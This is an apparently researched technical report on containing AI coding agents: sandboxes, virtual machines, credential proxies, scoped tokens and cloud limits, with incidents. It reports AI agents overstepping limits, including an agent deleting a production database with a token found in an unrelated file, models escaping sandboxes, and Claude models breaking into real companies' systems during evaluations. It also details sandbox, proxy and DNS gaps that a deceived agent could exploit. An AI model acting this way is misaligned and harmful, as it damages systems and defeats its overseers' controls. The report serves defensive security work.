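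| Actions from it express the developer's wishes | **Separate compartment:** the agent works in an enclosed environment that the host controls | All the agent's tools run inside, and no host program automatically runs what the agent writes |
| The sandbox separates the agent from the credentials | **No usable credentials:** the agent has none within its reach | Files, environment variables, sockets and open connections inside the compartment lead to nothing valuable |
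| Damage is limited and traceable | **Limited reach:** the host controls only low-value systems, or a person confirms each use of its access to valuable ones | Someone has traced where the credentials lead, and the laptop cannot give the confirmation by itself |

A compartment keeps the agent's mistakes away from the host, so the developer again decides what the host does, even though the agent is no more reliable than before.

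A laptop that controls nothing valuable can fail the other three conditions without putting the cloud at risk. Microsoft accepts personal devices for low-value systems for the same reason. If the laptop controls a production account, it must meet all four conditions. The confirmation matters most if the host is not clean or the agent escapes its compartment.

### Browse-down and the direction of control

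The NCSC's "browse-down" approach moves web browsing and outside email into a separate virtual machine or onto a remote computer. An attacker who takes over that environment should get no administrative access to the trusted environment. The NCSC lets each organisation decide how strong the separation should be.

A developer can easily get the direction of isolation wrong by keeping an ordinary laptop for browsing, email and coding, and creating a clean virtual machine on it just for cloud administration. The laptop supplies the virtual machine's memory, disk, screen and keyboard, so malware on the laptop can record the administrator's password as the developer types it, or send its own commands to the open session.

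If the developer instead administers the cloud from the host and does everything else in the virtual machine, malware that arrives by email lands in the virtual machine and has to break through the hypervisor to reach the administrator's session. Only this second arrangement protects the cloud, even though both may use identical software.

"Down" refers to trust, which can be confusing because a virtual machine runs on top of its host. The NCSC says the dirty environment must not be "underneath" the clean one. Microsoft's clean source principle leads to the same conclusion, since the host controls the virtual machine.

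For a developer who uses coding agents, browse-down means running the agent, the editor, the browser and all unfamiliar code in the virtual machine, and using the host for little except administration. This is about as inconvenient as a privileged access workstation, but it takes one computer instead of two. Most people who put an agent in a virtual machine move only the agent, as Claude Cowork does, so the host remains an ordinary laptop.

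### KVM-Agent

*Coding Agents in KVM* (Nagashima, 2026) presents a careful local design for small research groups. KVM is the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. The software, KVM-Agent, gives the agent a complete Ubuntu desktop in a virtual machine (the "guest"), where the agent can install and change anything. Nagashima intends each guest to serve only one project, but the software does not enforce this.

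The design trusts everything on the host side, including the user, the hardware, the Linux kernel and the virtualisation software. It does not trust the guest, where Nagashima assumes an attacker may run any command with full administrator rights. The guest has a firewall that blocks local network addresses, but an attacker with those rights can switch it off. Network limits that must survive a takeover therefore have to be on the host, where users must set them up themselves. By default, the guest can contact the whole internet.

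KVM-Agent closes most of the routes back to the host. The guest has no shared folders, no access to the host's Docker socket and no forwarded SSH agent. Account passwords, recovery codes and administrators' browser sessions stay on the host. For services that support it, the user opens the sign-in page in the host's browser and approves the agent's login, and the guest receives only a token.

Nagashima admits that an attacker in the guest can steal that token. Deleting the virtual machine doesn't disable the stolen copy, which keeps working until the user revokes it from the host. The design therefore only partly meets the condition that the guest hold no usable credentials. It replaces powerful credentials with weaker ones, and Nagashima recommends tokens that expire soon and cover a single project. For paid services, the provider should enforce a spending cap that the guest's token cannot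 change, because a budget alert does not stop the spending.

The shared clipboard is the most worrying part. It exists mainly so that users can copy sign-in addresses from the guest to the host's browser. Nagashima considers the convenience worth the risk, but a compromised guest could read a password that the user copies on the host. It could also supply a misleading sign-in address, so the user has to check carefully what they approve.

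KVM-Agent doesn't make the host clean either, since its user can still read email there, next to the administrator's browser session. Nagashima's team has used the software in four projects and found the upkeep manageable, but has not yet tested its controls against a fully compromised guest. Speed is probably not a serious objection. Nagashima cites a benchmark in which KVM compiled the Linux kernel at 95.9% of bare-metal speed.

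### The Apache project's layers

Volunteers at the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, handle reports of security flaws before they become public. Apache Magpie is a set of tools that helps them do such work with coding agents. Potiuk (2026), in *RFC-AI-0002*, explains why its standard setup does not use a virtual machine: one would cut the agent off from the developer's own editor and saved logins. The setup instead adds layers on an ordinary laptop:

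1. A small program starts the agent with a short list of permitted environment variables and drops the rest, including cloud and GitHub tokens.
2. The sandbox blocks commands from reading the home folder, except for listed paths.
3. Permission rules stop the agent's own file tools from opening credential files, and block the command-line tools of the large cloud providers.
4. The developer has to confirm any action that other people would notice, such as publishing code.

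This is much stricter than Claude Code's defaults. Potiuk also gives three quick tests, each of which should fail: reading the AWS credentials file, printing an AWS key from the environment and fetching an outside web page. Developers should repeat them after every Claude Code upgrade, because the sandbox's behaviour sometimes changes.

The setup is still not a separate compartment. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* acknowledges that it does not eliminate the risk of stolen secrets but "reduces it to the project tree", meaning the project's own files. That slightly understates the remaining risk, because GitHub's command-line tool runs outside the sandbox to reach its saved login, though the developer still has to confirm any changes it makes.

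Potiuk takes approval fatigue seriously. An early rule required confirmation of every GitHub command, including harmless reads. Reads that the rules cannot distinguish from writes still cause prompts, and checking thirty issue trackers can produce a hundred of them. Magpie now has a read-only command that runs without confirmation and a separate command for writes that always requires it. Potiuk rejects an earlier idea of trusting any command that named a read-only task as its caller, because the agent writes the command and can put any name in it. Hardy's compiler had the same problem with a customer-supplied file name.

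### Keys that need a touch

Magpie also supports a hardware security key, a small device that stores a private key and signs only after someone touches it. In Potiuk's setup, the developer must touch the device to sign a commit (a recorded code change) but not to log in to the repository. Most logins only download code, and the developer already has to confirm each upload, so requiring a touch to log in would distract the developer for little benefit.

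This is stronger than a prompt on the screen, because no software on the laptop can touch the key. But there are gaps:

- After one touch, the recommended setting permits further signatures for 15 seconds, so that a developer can sign a dozen commits at once. An injected instruction can use the same 15 seconds. A stricter setting demands a touch every time.
- The touch proves that somebody is there, but not that they know what they are signing. A developer who expects to sign one commit may sign the agent's instead, much as Bybit's signers approved a transfer they had not seen.
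- Potiuk argues that an upload can contain only commits that someone has approved by touch. That is true only if the repository rejects unsigned commits, since Git can also create commits without a signature.

A hardware key protects only the operations that use it. The token used to delete PocketOS's database was a string in a file, so a hardware key in the same laptop would not have prevented the deletion. The machine meets the condition of limited reach only if the cloud service itself requires confirmation with the key.

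### Five set-ups compared

| Set-up | Clean host | Separate compartment | No usable credentials | Limited reach | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby laptop with only a model key | No | No | No, the agent uses the key | Yes, with a spending cap | Good enough |
| Company laptop signed in as cloud administrator, with a process sandbox | No | Partly, because some tools run outside | No, commands can read key files by default | No | Fails |
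| The same laptop, with the agent in a virtual machine without credentials | No | Yes, if the host doesn't run the agent's files unchecked | Yes | No | Contains the agent, but is not a bastion |
| Laptop as a window onto a remote machine | Usually not | Yes, the remote machine | Depends on what the remote machine holds | Depends on what both machines control | Can work |
| Researcher's agent that reaches a shared cluster over SSH | No | No, commands run in the researcher's cluster account | No, the agent can use the open connection | Rarely | Fails unless the centre restricts the connection |

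A hobby laptop can serve as a bastion because the worst an attacker can do with its cloud access is run up a bill. That changes as soon as its owner adds a token that can publish a software package other people install. The Shai-Hulud worm used stolen npm tokens of this kind to publish infected versions of its victims' packages.

On the company laptop with a process sandbox, the administrator's login is a bigger problem than the sandbox. If the developer signed out of that account before starting the agent, a deceived agent would have much less to steal, though malware could still wait for the next login.

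The virtual machine is sufficient if the only concern is the danger that the agent adds, since the agent cannot use the administrator's credentials. But the developer still reads email on the host while signed in as administrator, so malware could reach the cloud as it did in the Safe theft. The developer can also easily lose the protection against the agent, for example by putting a repository token in the virtual machine or running the agent's code on the host.

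A remote machine is a proper browse-down arrangement only if the laptop is clean, because malware on the laptop can take over the connection and do whatever the remote machine can do. Connections should start only from the laptop, as in Nagashima's recommended rules, which let the laptop open connections to the guest but block the guest from opening connections to the laptop. SSH agent forwarding undermines this because it lets programs on the remote machine log in elsewhere with the laptop's keys. OpenBSD's *ssh_config*, the manual for the most common SSH program, warns that an attacker who gets around file permissions on the remote machine cannot copy those keys but can still use them. A remote machine also does little to protect the cloud if the laptop stays signed in as administrator.

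### What a reused SSH connection does to login checks

Many researchers use an agent on their laptop to work on a cluster shared with hundreds of other people. The cluster usually requires a second login factor, which an agent cannot supply. *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, MIT's guide for users of its computer science laboratory (CSAIL), recommends the same kind of shared connection as Duke University does. Before starting the agent, the researcher opens the connection by hand and approves the login through DUO, a second-factor service. The agent's SSH commands then go through that connection. The researcher does not need to approve another login until the connection closes, which happens after 30 minutes without any open session.

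Only idle time counts towards those 30 minutes, so an agent that runs a command every few minutes can keep the connection open all night on a single approval. Safe's session tokens, by contrast, expired after 12 hours even if they were in use. The second factor shows that the researcher was present when the connection opened, but not who or what sent the later commands.

A hardware key that requires a touch does not protect a reused SSH connection, because the key signs only during login and a command that reuses the connection does not log in again. OpenSSH can be set to ask for confirmation each time something reuses a connection, but an agent that opens hundreds of sessions would trigger hundreds of prompts.

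Reusing SSH connections also weakens checks on the server. UCLA's *ssh multiplexing with ControlMaster* (2026) suggests connection sharing for users whose many logins trigger the rules against password guessing. MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection Strategy for SSH Session Hijacking* (2025), part of a public catalogue of attack methods, lists unusual movement between computers over SSH "without new authentication events" as a warning sign. An agent that reuses a connection can produce a similar pattern, so administrators may struggle to tell it from an intruder.

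MIT's advice is sound because the agent never handles the researcher's password or second factor and has no reason to keep trying to log in. Repeated failures at MIT block the laptop's network address for two minutes at first, and each new block lasts twice as long as the one before. The tenth would last about 17 hours and affect everyone who shares the address. MIT's jump host follows Ranum's old rule that users should not be able to log in to the host itself, but it still lets the agent through on the researcher's login.

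### What the computing centres allow

The centres largely agree about who is responsible for an agent's actions. Harvard FASRC's *AI Agents on the FASRC Clusters* makes account holders responsible for whatever their agents do, and CHTC, a computing centre at the University of Wisconsin, does not accept "The agent did it" as an excuse for deleted data or exposed credentials. These rules assign responsibility but do not prevent an agent from running a harmful command.

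Institutions agree much less about where the agent should run. MIT and Purdue RCAC prefer the laptop. Texas Tech University's *Security and Privacy* restricts agents to compute nodes, the machines that do the heavy calculations. NERSC, a US national computing centre, usually lets users start them on shared login nodes. Aalto University in Finland has a separate login server for coding tools, although its *AI Agents on HPC* states that there is no officially approved way to use agents on its systems. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre, forbids AI editor extensions that run on the cluster over SSH, because they may contact outside AI services from there. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* describes a safety layer that the University of Southern California built for Claude Code and Codex.

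Most of these rules protect the cluster from overload or its data from outside services. They do less to protect the researcher's credentials. An agent on the laptop puts little strain on the login nodes, but it runs next to the researcher's browser, email and keys. An agent on the cluster runs apart from these, but it can usually read every file the researcher can. NERSC notes this about its recommended mode, which limits only where the agent can write.

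The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* has the strictest rules. It prohibits agents from acting repeatedly unless a person approves each action. Its examples include changing code, running it and trying again, which is how coding agents normally work. The policy also does not count instructions in a prompt as oversight, and the success of prompt injection supports that position. Its reliance on human approval is harder to defend, because Anthropic's paid testers rarely rejected a dangerous command. The rule is also difficult to enforce when the agent runs on a laptop, because the cluster receives ordinary SSH commands.

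Purdue recommends a setup in which "the security boundary is the SSH session itself". An agent that reuses an open session is already past that boundary.

Canada's national research clusters offer a narrower alternative. According to the University of Alberta's *Automation in the context of multifactor authentication*, researchers can apply to use automation nodes that do not require a second factor. They need a separate SSH key that works only from listed network addresses, blocks forwarding and most interactive use, and runs only a specified command or a script that accepts certain commands.

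How much a restricted key limits an agent depends on which commands it allows. A key that can submit jobs to the cluster's scheduler is broader than it looks, because a job can run almost any program the researcher could. A key that allows only file transfers is much safer. The agent can write and upload a job, and the researcher reads it before submitting it, which is close to what Fred Hutch recommends. The agent could still overwrite a script that the researcher later runs without checking.

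## Keeping credentials where the agent cannot read them

Without credentials, an agent in a virtual machine can neither damage the cloud account directly nor do useful work in it. A credential proxy lets the agent use a service without reading the credential. The proxy runs outside the virtual machine and adds the credential to each request it approves.

Anthropic recommends such a proxy for deployments that need more protection than Claude Code's defaults, but offers this as guidance for building a system, not as a product. Docker and Infisical, which makes software for storing secrets, offer finished products. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) presents a research design, with open-source code, that checks requests in more detail.

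### One request through a credential proxy

Suppose an agent wants to add an entry to a project's bug list on GitHub. The request goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent sends the request with a placeholder where the GitHub token should be, or with no login details at all.
2. The sandbox blocks direct connections to the internet, so the request goes to the proxy.
3. The proxy decrypts the request. This works only if programs in the sandbox trust the proxy's own certificate, since otherwise they would refuse the connection.
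4. The proxy checks whether its rules allow this credential for this destination and, in stricter designs, for this operation.
5. It inserts the real token, encrypts the request again and sends it to GitHub.
6. It records the request and passes GitHub's reply back to the agent.

The token never enters the sandbox, so the agent cannot print it, save it or pass it to the model's provider. A service's reply could still reveal it, for example by repeating the login details in an error message. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a filter that masks secrets in replies. It covers only secrets that users define themselves, and Docker warns that the filter cannot recognise every form a secret might take.

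How much a proxy protects also depends on its settings. Infisical's local version runs on the laptop beside the agent and puts the agent in a process sandbox that hides credential files and the SSH agent's socket. By default, the proxy forwards requests to addresses that match no rule, but without adding a credential. The keys are safe, but the agent can send project files to an unknown server unless the developer sets the proxy to block unmatched addresses. Infisical logs individual requests only if the developer turns this on, and at its normal level of detail the log omits unmatched requests. On some Linux computers, the sandbox cannot set up a private network. Infisical then prints a warning and continues, and a tool that ignores the proxy settings can connect to the internet directly.

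The attacker in the Cowork upload case supplied their own key, which Anthropic's second proxy now rejects. Vercel, which runs sandboxes for other companies' code, handles this by overwriting any credentials that sandboxed code puts in a matching request. Docker does the same for encrypted requests but forwards unencrypted ones with the sandbox's credentials unchanged.

Replacing a placeholder with the real credential in a proxy doesn't work for every connection. Infisical handles only web requests, so it cannot add a credential to an SSH login. AWS tools use the secret key to sign each request and never send the key itself, so the proxy would have to sign the request instead of replacing a placeholder. Anthropic suggests a custom tool as an alternative. The agent asks the tool for an action, and a service outside the sandbox logs in and carries it out. This avoids decrypting the agent's traffic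 but requires writing the tool.

### Theft and misuse

According to LangChain's *How auth proxy secures network access for LangSmith agent sandboxes*, an agent needs the access a credential provides but not the credential itself. Hiding the credential doesn't stop a deceived agent from misusing that access.

With SSH agent forwarding, which Docker offers for its sandboxes, programs in the sandbox can use the developer's keys but cannot copy them.

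| | Theft | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| What happens | Someone copies the credential | The agent makes a harmful request through the proxy |
| From where | Anywhere the service accepts it | Only from the sandbox |
| For how long | Until the credential expires or someone revokes it | While the sandbox is connected |
| With what permissions | All that the credential has | Those that the credential and the proxy's rules both allow |
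| Who has a record | The service | The service and, if logging is on, the proxy |

A proxy prevents credential theft as long as it works correctly and the agent cannot escape the sandbox. With a proxy in the February exercise at Anthropic, Claude would have had no credentials file to send. But misusing credentials through a proxy can be just as destructive as stealing them, while the misuse lasts. The agent at PocketOS did its damage with one request in nine seconds, and a proxy that allowed the request would at best have recorded it.

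Stricter rules reduce what an agent can misuse. In Zhao's example, the proxy adds a GitHub token only to requests that read or create something in one organisation's repositories, or that read the user's own profile. It refuses requests to delete things or to publish code as a gist, GitHub's format for sharing short pieces of text, even if the token permits them.

Zhao ran 80 attacks against Aegis OS, and none succeeded. Ten of them tried to abuse a credential through the proxy, for example by sending it to an unauthorized address or attempting a forbidden operation on GitHub. All ten succeeded when the credential rules were switched off. Zhao concedes that this result is partly by design, because each group of attacks targeted one component. The tests are good evidence that the rules do what Zhao intended, but weaker evidence that they would stop an attacker who plans around them.

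Zhao also admits that rules of this kind can't stop an agent with permission to file bug reports from pasting the company's source code into one, which is a leak if outsiders can read the report. Aegis OS scans outgoing requests for keys in familiar formats, but this won't catch ordinary source code.

Docker's built-in rules for GitHub are looser. The proxy adds the stored token to requests for six addresses, including the one for gists. A deceived agent could probably publish project files under the developer's name, unless the token's permissions or a separate network rule prevented it.

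### An identity for the agent

A proxy that uses the developer's credentials still acts as the developer. Infisical's local proxy fetches secrets with the developer's login and records its activity under the developer's email address. Infisical argues that "a permission boundary between you and yourself would be theater", since the developer could already read those secrets.

An agent doesn't always do what the developer wants, so AWS recommends giving agents their own identities, with narrower permissions and separate log entries. This also lets a company revoke an agent's access without locking out the developer.

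Teleport's *Secure Agent Environment* recommends separate identities for the user, the agent and the agent's environment. It also recommends tying each agent to the person who started it, so that people remain accountable for what their agents do. Teleport sells a product built on this design, but its decision to put sandboxing first is sensible, because an agent that can find the developer's keys can use them instead of its own identity. The agent at PocketOS did much the same with a token it found in an unrelated file.

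A common way to create such an identity is token exchange. RFC 8693, published in 2020, defines it for OAuth, a widely used standard for giving programs limited access to an account. For a coding agent, the exchange could work like this:

1. The developer logs in as usual, and a trusted program outside the sandbox receives the developer's token.
2. The program sends this token to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, along with a second token that identifies the agent. It also names the service and the permissions that the task requires.
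3. The server checks whether this agent may act for this developer, and issues a new token.
4. The agent, or a proxy on its behalf, uses the new token and never receives the developer's.

The new token can name both the developer and the agent (delegation, in the standard's terms) or make the agent indistinguishable from the developer (impersonation). With impersonation, the logs cannot show which of them acted. The standard does not require the new token to grant less access than the old one or to expire sooner. All of this depends on how the company sets up its server.

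The exchange does not link the two tokens afterwards, which lets a company cancel the agent's token while the developer keeps working. But cancelling the developer's login doesn't necessarily cancel the agent's token, so after a break-in the security team has to cancel both.

Some products let the developer choose how much access to pass on to the agent. When sandboxed code needs to use LangChain's own service, LangChain's *Sandbox auth proxy* can give it either every permission the caller can delegate or only those on an explicit list. The first option is easier, but it gives the agent nearly all of the developer's permissions.

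The new token can also be short-lived. Lens' *Credential Bindings*, part of the manual for a tool that manages server clusters, describes tokens that last 60 seconds. The proxy forwards requests under the agent's own name and team, and fetches a new token before the old one expires. A thief who copied a token could use it for a minute at most, but the short lifetime does not stop a deceived agent, because the proxy keeps renewing the token while the agent works.

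Work on standards for agent identity is at an early stage. In August, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argued for a strong identity foundation for agents. Another NIST blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed in October. Neither post is binding.

In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (2026) reports that the guidelines advise federal agencies and cloud providers on how to issue, verify and revoke tokens securely. Agents' tokens need the same care, but securing them does not settle how an agent should prove its identity. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that in August the US government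 had no unified system for this across its agencies.

### A worked AWS session policy

AWS has its own way of producing a narrower credential. A role in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on for a limited time. Whoever requests the role can attach a session policy, a further list of permitted actions. The resulting session can do only what both lists allow:

session permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy

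Suppose a developer wants an agent to find out why a service in the staging environment keeps crashing. The developer's role grants far more access than this task needs, so the developer requests a session for the agent with a short policy limiting the agent's access.

| Action | Role allows it | Session policy allows it | Agent can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the staging logs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
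| Restart the staging service | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change the staging service's settings | Yes | No | No |
| Delete a production backup | Yes | No | No |
| Read billing reports | No | Yes | No |

The agent can read logs and restart the service. It cannot delete the backup, even though the developer can. It also cannot read the billing reports, because a session policy can only remove permissions. However, if a storage bucket's own policy grants access to this session by name, the session policy does not limit that grant.

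The developer or a program outside the sandbox has to request the role, because an agent that could request it could leave out the session policy and get everything the role allows.

AWS tools use credentials to sign their requests, so the simplest arrangement is to put the temporary credential inside the sandbox, where a deceived agent can leak it. A thief could then perform the same two actions until the session expires, and the developer can limit the session to as little as 15 minutes. This is much less harmful than leaking the developer's own credentials, but access to the logs may still be dangerous if the staging service writes passwords into them.

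The session's name appears in AWS's logs, so the developer can use it to label the session as the agent's. The usual way to revoke a session blocks every session of the same role that began before a chosen time, so if the agent and the developer share a role, both have to start new sessions. Giving the agent a separate role avoids this.

### Services that offer only broad tokens

Many services do not issue narrow tokens, so a developer who needs one small operation gets a token for the whole account. A token exchange cannot produce a type of token that the service does not offer.

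The objection holds against token exchange and session policies. It is weaker against a proxy, which can restrict what an agent does with a broad token without changing the token itself. Even if the GitHub token in Zhao's example permits deletions, the agent cannot use it to delete anything when its only route to GitHub is a proxy that blocks deletions.

How well this works depends on the service. Zhao's rules check a request's address and its method, which roughly indicates whether the request reads, creates or deletes something. Railway, where PocketOS lost its database, has a GraphQL interface, in which very different operations go to the same address with the same method. Only the content of the request distinguishes creating a web domain from deleting a volume. A rule based on addresses and methods would have let the deletion through. The proxy would also have to read the content, and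 someone would have to write and maintain rules for every operation that matters.

The custom tool that Anthropic suggests seems better suited to such cases. PocketOS could have kept its token outside the sandbox, in a small service that let the agent only add or remove domains. The agent could not then have used the token to delete anything else. A tool like this can be short enough to review in full, like Ranum and Avolio's substitute mail program. For more dangerous operations, it could wait for the developer to confirm with a hardware key.

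The objection still partly holds, because the token in the proxy or the tool is broad, and anyone who obtains it there can do everything it permits.

### The Docker Sandboxes flaw

Docker Sandboxes runs coding agents in virtual machines on the developer's computer and keeps the agents' keys outside those machines, behind a proxy. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that the proxy could send a developer's real keys to an attacker. The company's *CVE-2026-136998* disclosed the flaw on 30 November 2026.

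The flaw concerned kits, which are packaged agent configurations that developers can download from third parties. A kit lists the services it needs and the addresses that should receive each key. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains what went wrong:

1. A developer approved a kit's request to use an Anthropic key with Anthropic's own address.
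2. Docker recorded the approved address.
3. A later version of the kit named a different address.
4. When the developer next created a sandbox with the kit, the proxy checked only that an approval for Anthropic existed. It never read the recorded address.
5. The proxy sent the key to the new address without asking again.

Kennedy demonstrated this with a dummy key and a test server, and nobody has reported a real attack. The flaw existed for 76 days, from version 0.43.0 on 15 September until Docker fixed it in version 0.55.0. Kennedy tested only the Anthropic connection, but 13 built-in services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Google, use the same mechanism.

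The proxy had the authority to use the key, and the attacker supplied the destination, much as Tymshare's customer supplied the name of the billing file. The attacker did not have to deceive the agent or break out of the virtual machine. The flaw came with the consent system, a feature meant to give developers more control over their keys.

Kennedy rates the vulnerability's severity at 6.9 and Docker at 5.6 on the same ten-point scale, and they disagree on whether to count harm to the account behind a stolen key. In its description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), Docker stresses that the developer must already have approved the service and then launched the modified kit. That is a real restriction, but developers update their tools all the time. Harm to the account surely matters most for anyone deciding whether to trust a proxy with cloud keys.

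The flaw does not show that developers would be safer without a proxy, because a malicious kit could have read keys stored inside the sandbox without waiting for an update. But a proxy may encourage developers to try kits from strangers, and Docker makes a stored key available to every sandbox on the computer by default. A single malicious kit could therefore take the key that all of a developer's projects use.

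Docker's log also would not have revealed a theft, because it showed an allowed connection but not that the proxy had added a key to it. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) advises developers to upgrade, review their approvals, and replace their keys if they detect suspicious activity. Developers who updated third-party kits during those 76 days should probably replace their keys even if they find nothing suspicious.

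According to its release notes, Docker had already tightened a related check on 3 November by stopping the proxy from inserting user-defined secrets that had no listed destination. Docker now asks for approval again if a kit requests additional addresses.

The old advice for bastion hosts applies almost unchanged to a credential proxy, because security now depends on the proxy. It should do little, and someone should review each function separately. Docker's proxy handles model keys, OAuth logins, software registry logins and user-defined secrets, each with its own rules, so a check could easily be written but never connected.

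Docker's and Infisical's local proxies also run on the developer's laptop. Docker stores keys in the operating system's keychain, or in an ordinary file on Linux computers without one, and Infisical holds them in the proxy's memory. Malware that the developer starts outside the sandbox, like the application that let attackers into Safe, can still try to steal the keys or the login that fetches them.

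## Running agents on separate machines and setting limits in the cloud account

Docker's and Infisical's local proxies share a computer with the developer's browser, email and saved logins. A developer can better isolate the agent from these by running it on a separate machine, created for one task and erased afterwards. The company can also set limits in its cloud account, and the provider enforces them no matter which computer a request comes from.

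### The life of a disposable machine

Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub all offer coding agents that run on such machines. The details differ, but a task goes roughly as follows:

1. The provider starts a fresh virtual machine or container from a standard image.
2. The machine fetches the project's repository and runs a setup script that installs the tools the project needs.
3. The provider applies the network rules that the developer or the organisation has chosen.
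4. The agent edits code and runs tests. The developer can watch or close the laptop.
5. The agent returns a proposed change, such as a new branch in the repository.
6. The provider erases the machine.

The developer's home folder, browser sessions and other projects never reach this machine. Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that a session includes whatever the repository contains, and nothing that exists only on the laptop. The repository may still contain a forgotten password, or hooks and MCP servers that someone has tampered with. But malicious code started by those hooks or servers has much less to steal than it would on a laptop. Mistral's *Sandbox environment* describes a similar product whose sandbox cannot reach the developer's computer.

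Erasure is less prompt and thorough than the list suggests. Anthropic reclaims a machine only after a period of inactivity. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex keeps a copy of the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and for business customers, everyone who uses the same environment shares that copy. OpenAI makes secrets available to the setup script and removes them before the agent starts. But if the script writes a secret to a file, the file would presumably stay in the container, where the agent could read it.

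### The three exits

In *Tracekit Box*, Ghosh (2026) argues that an agent needs a network, credentials and a way to hand back its work, and that it can do harm through each. Erasing the machine does not undo anything the agent has already done outside it by these means.

Tracekit Box is an open-source system that runs each job in its own small virtual machine. The machine has no network card and can communicate only through a few channels that the host controls. A team can run Tracekit Box on its own Linux server or on a build runner. The table compares it with three commercial products.

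| | Network | Credentials | Returned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud session | Package registries, GitHub and other listed addresses by default | Git credentials stay outside the machine | A branch on GitHub |
| Codex cloud | Off by default while the agent works | The setup script can use secrets, but the agent cannot | A list of changes, which the developer can turn into a pull request |
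| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | GitHub and a recommended list of addresses by default | The agent can only make simple pushes to one branch | A draft pull request, which a person has to merge |
| Tracekit Box | Listed addresses, while others wait for a person's approval | The machine holds placeholders, and a proxy adds the real values | A patch, which the host checks file by file |

E2B, which rents out remote sandboxes for agents, notes that they can reach the open internet unless the customer restricts them. Its instructions for Codex also have the user pass the model's API key into the sandbox as an environment variable, which commands there can probably read. This set-up protects the laptop but leaves the key and the project at risk.

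Remote machines let an organisation set network rules once, instead of relying on each developer's settings. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced this feature in April. Administrators can turn the firewall on for every repository and stop individual repositories from adding allowed addresses, although by default each repository still controls its own settings. In July, Anthropic had no equivalent list of allowed addresses that administrators could impose on every member's environments.

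These firewalls have gaps much like those of the sandboxes on a laptop. GitHub warns that its firewall covers only processes the agent starts through its shell tool, not MCP servers or setup steps. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, connectors to outside services bypass the allowlist because their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. Anthropic says that even with network access off, the session can still contact the model, and data may leave that way.

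Tracekit Box closes some less obvious routes out of the virtual machine. The virtual machine cannot look up internet addresses, so the host does it. Ghosh cites an incident OpenAI reported in September 2026, in which a research agent reached an outside chatbot through the address lookup system (DNS), which the network filter did not cover. But project data can still leave through an approved address, such as a service that fetches material from other sites on request.

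The session also still has access to the repository. Anthropic's proxy lets a session push only to its current branch, and limits its GitHub requests to repositories attached to that session. The service's own GitHub permission can be much wider. In Classmethod's *What I learned from using Claude Code on the web*, a user who had selected four repositories found that new sessions could start on others. The proxy would limit someone who stole one session's access, but someone who took over the service's connection to GitHub might reach every repository.

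The returned code can do the most damage if it runs automatically. In the worked example of what a laptop can reach, a pushed change triggered a build that went straight to production. A push from a disposable machine would do the same. GitHub has the strictest defaults among the commercial products here. Copilot cannot approve or merge its own pull request, and the person who requested the work cannot approve it either. Automated workflows do not start until someone with write access reviews the code and allows them to run.

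Tracekit Box requires explicit consent before a patch can change files that control the build system, the editor or the next agent run, since programs on the host may act on those files. On GitHub, Ghosh suggests splitting the work into three jobs. In the first, the agent works in the box. The second has no secrets and runs the code the agent wrote. The third can change the repository but runs no code from it.

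An agent can affect systems outside its machine just by posting a comment. Claude Code can watch a pull request and reply to reviewers under the developer's name. Some teams have automation that deploys infrastructure when someone posts a certain comment, and Anthropic warns that Claude's replies can trigger it.

Ghosh reports that all 13 end-to-end checks passed. Automated testing with malformed input found nine flaws, which have since been fixed. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong site while the log showed only the approved one. Nobody has yet tested the box by instructing a capable agent to escape from it. In every set-up Ghosh reports, another program running under the same user account on the host could forge the records, so if a developer runs Tracekit Box on a laptop, malware on that laptop could forge them.

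### Test environments that were open to the internet

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. The exercises ran on separate machines that should have had no internet connection. Claude's prompts stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online.

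Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor the outside partner that built the exercises knew about the misconfiguration. Claude did not need to break out of anything, unlike the OpenAI models that had escaped their sandbox through an unknown vulnerability. Running the exercises away from Anthropic's own systems protected those systems, but not the companies at the other end of the open connection.

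One incident from January also went unnoticed until August, when Anthropic found it. The runs involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone monitoring them live would have had time to intervene.

Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. That supports the use of isolated machines, but it also means that a description of the isolation is not enough. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks evaluators to do the following, among other things:

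- Before every evaluation, check that the sandbox can contact only the model, and keep the API key outside it.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.
- Check that the task is solvable, because an agent that cannot complete it often looks for other ways.
- Phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment.

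The last point matters because Claude tended to interpret signs of the real internet as part of the simulation it had been told about. If someone makes a configuration mistake, a claim that the machine is offline becomes misleading, but an instruction not to use the internet still makes sense.

A developer's remote machine can have the same kind of configuration error, even though ordinary coding differs from these exercises, which ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. The obvious precaution is to try to reach a forbidden address from inside the machine, as Potiuk recommends for a laptop sandbox, and to repeat the test whenever the configuration changes.

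### Limits in the cloud account

A request to delete a cloud database has to go through the cloud provider, which can refuse it whatever happens on the agent's machine. AWS advises companies to assume that an agent may use any permission it has, whatever the task. On that assumption, a company deciding whether to grant a permission has to consider how much damage the agent could do with it, as well as whether the agent needs it.

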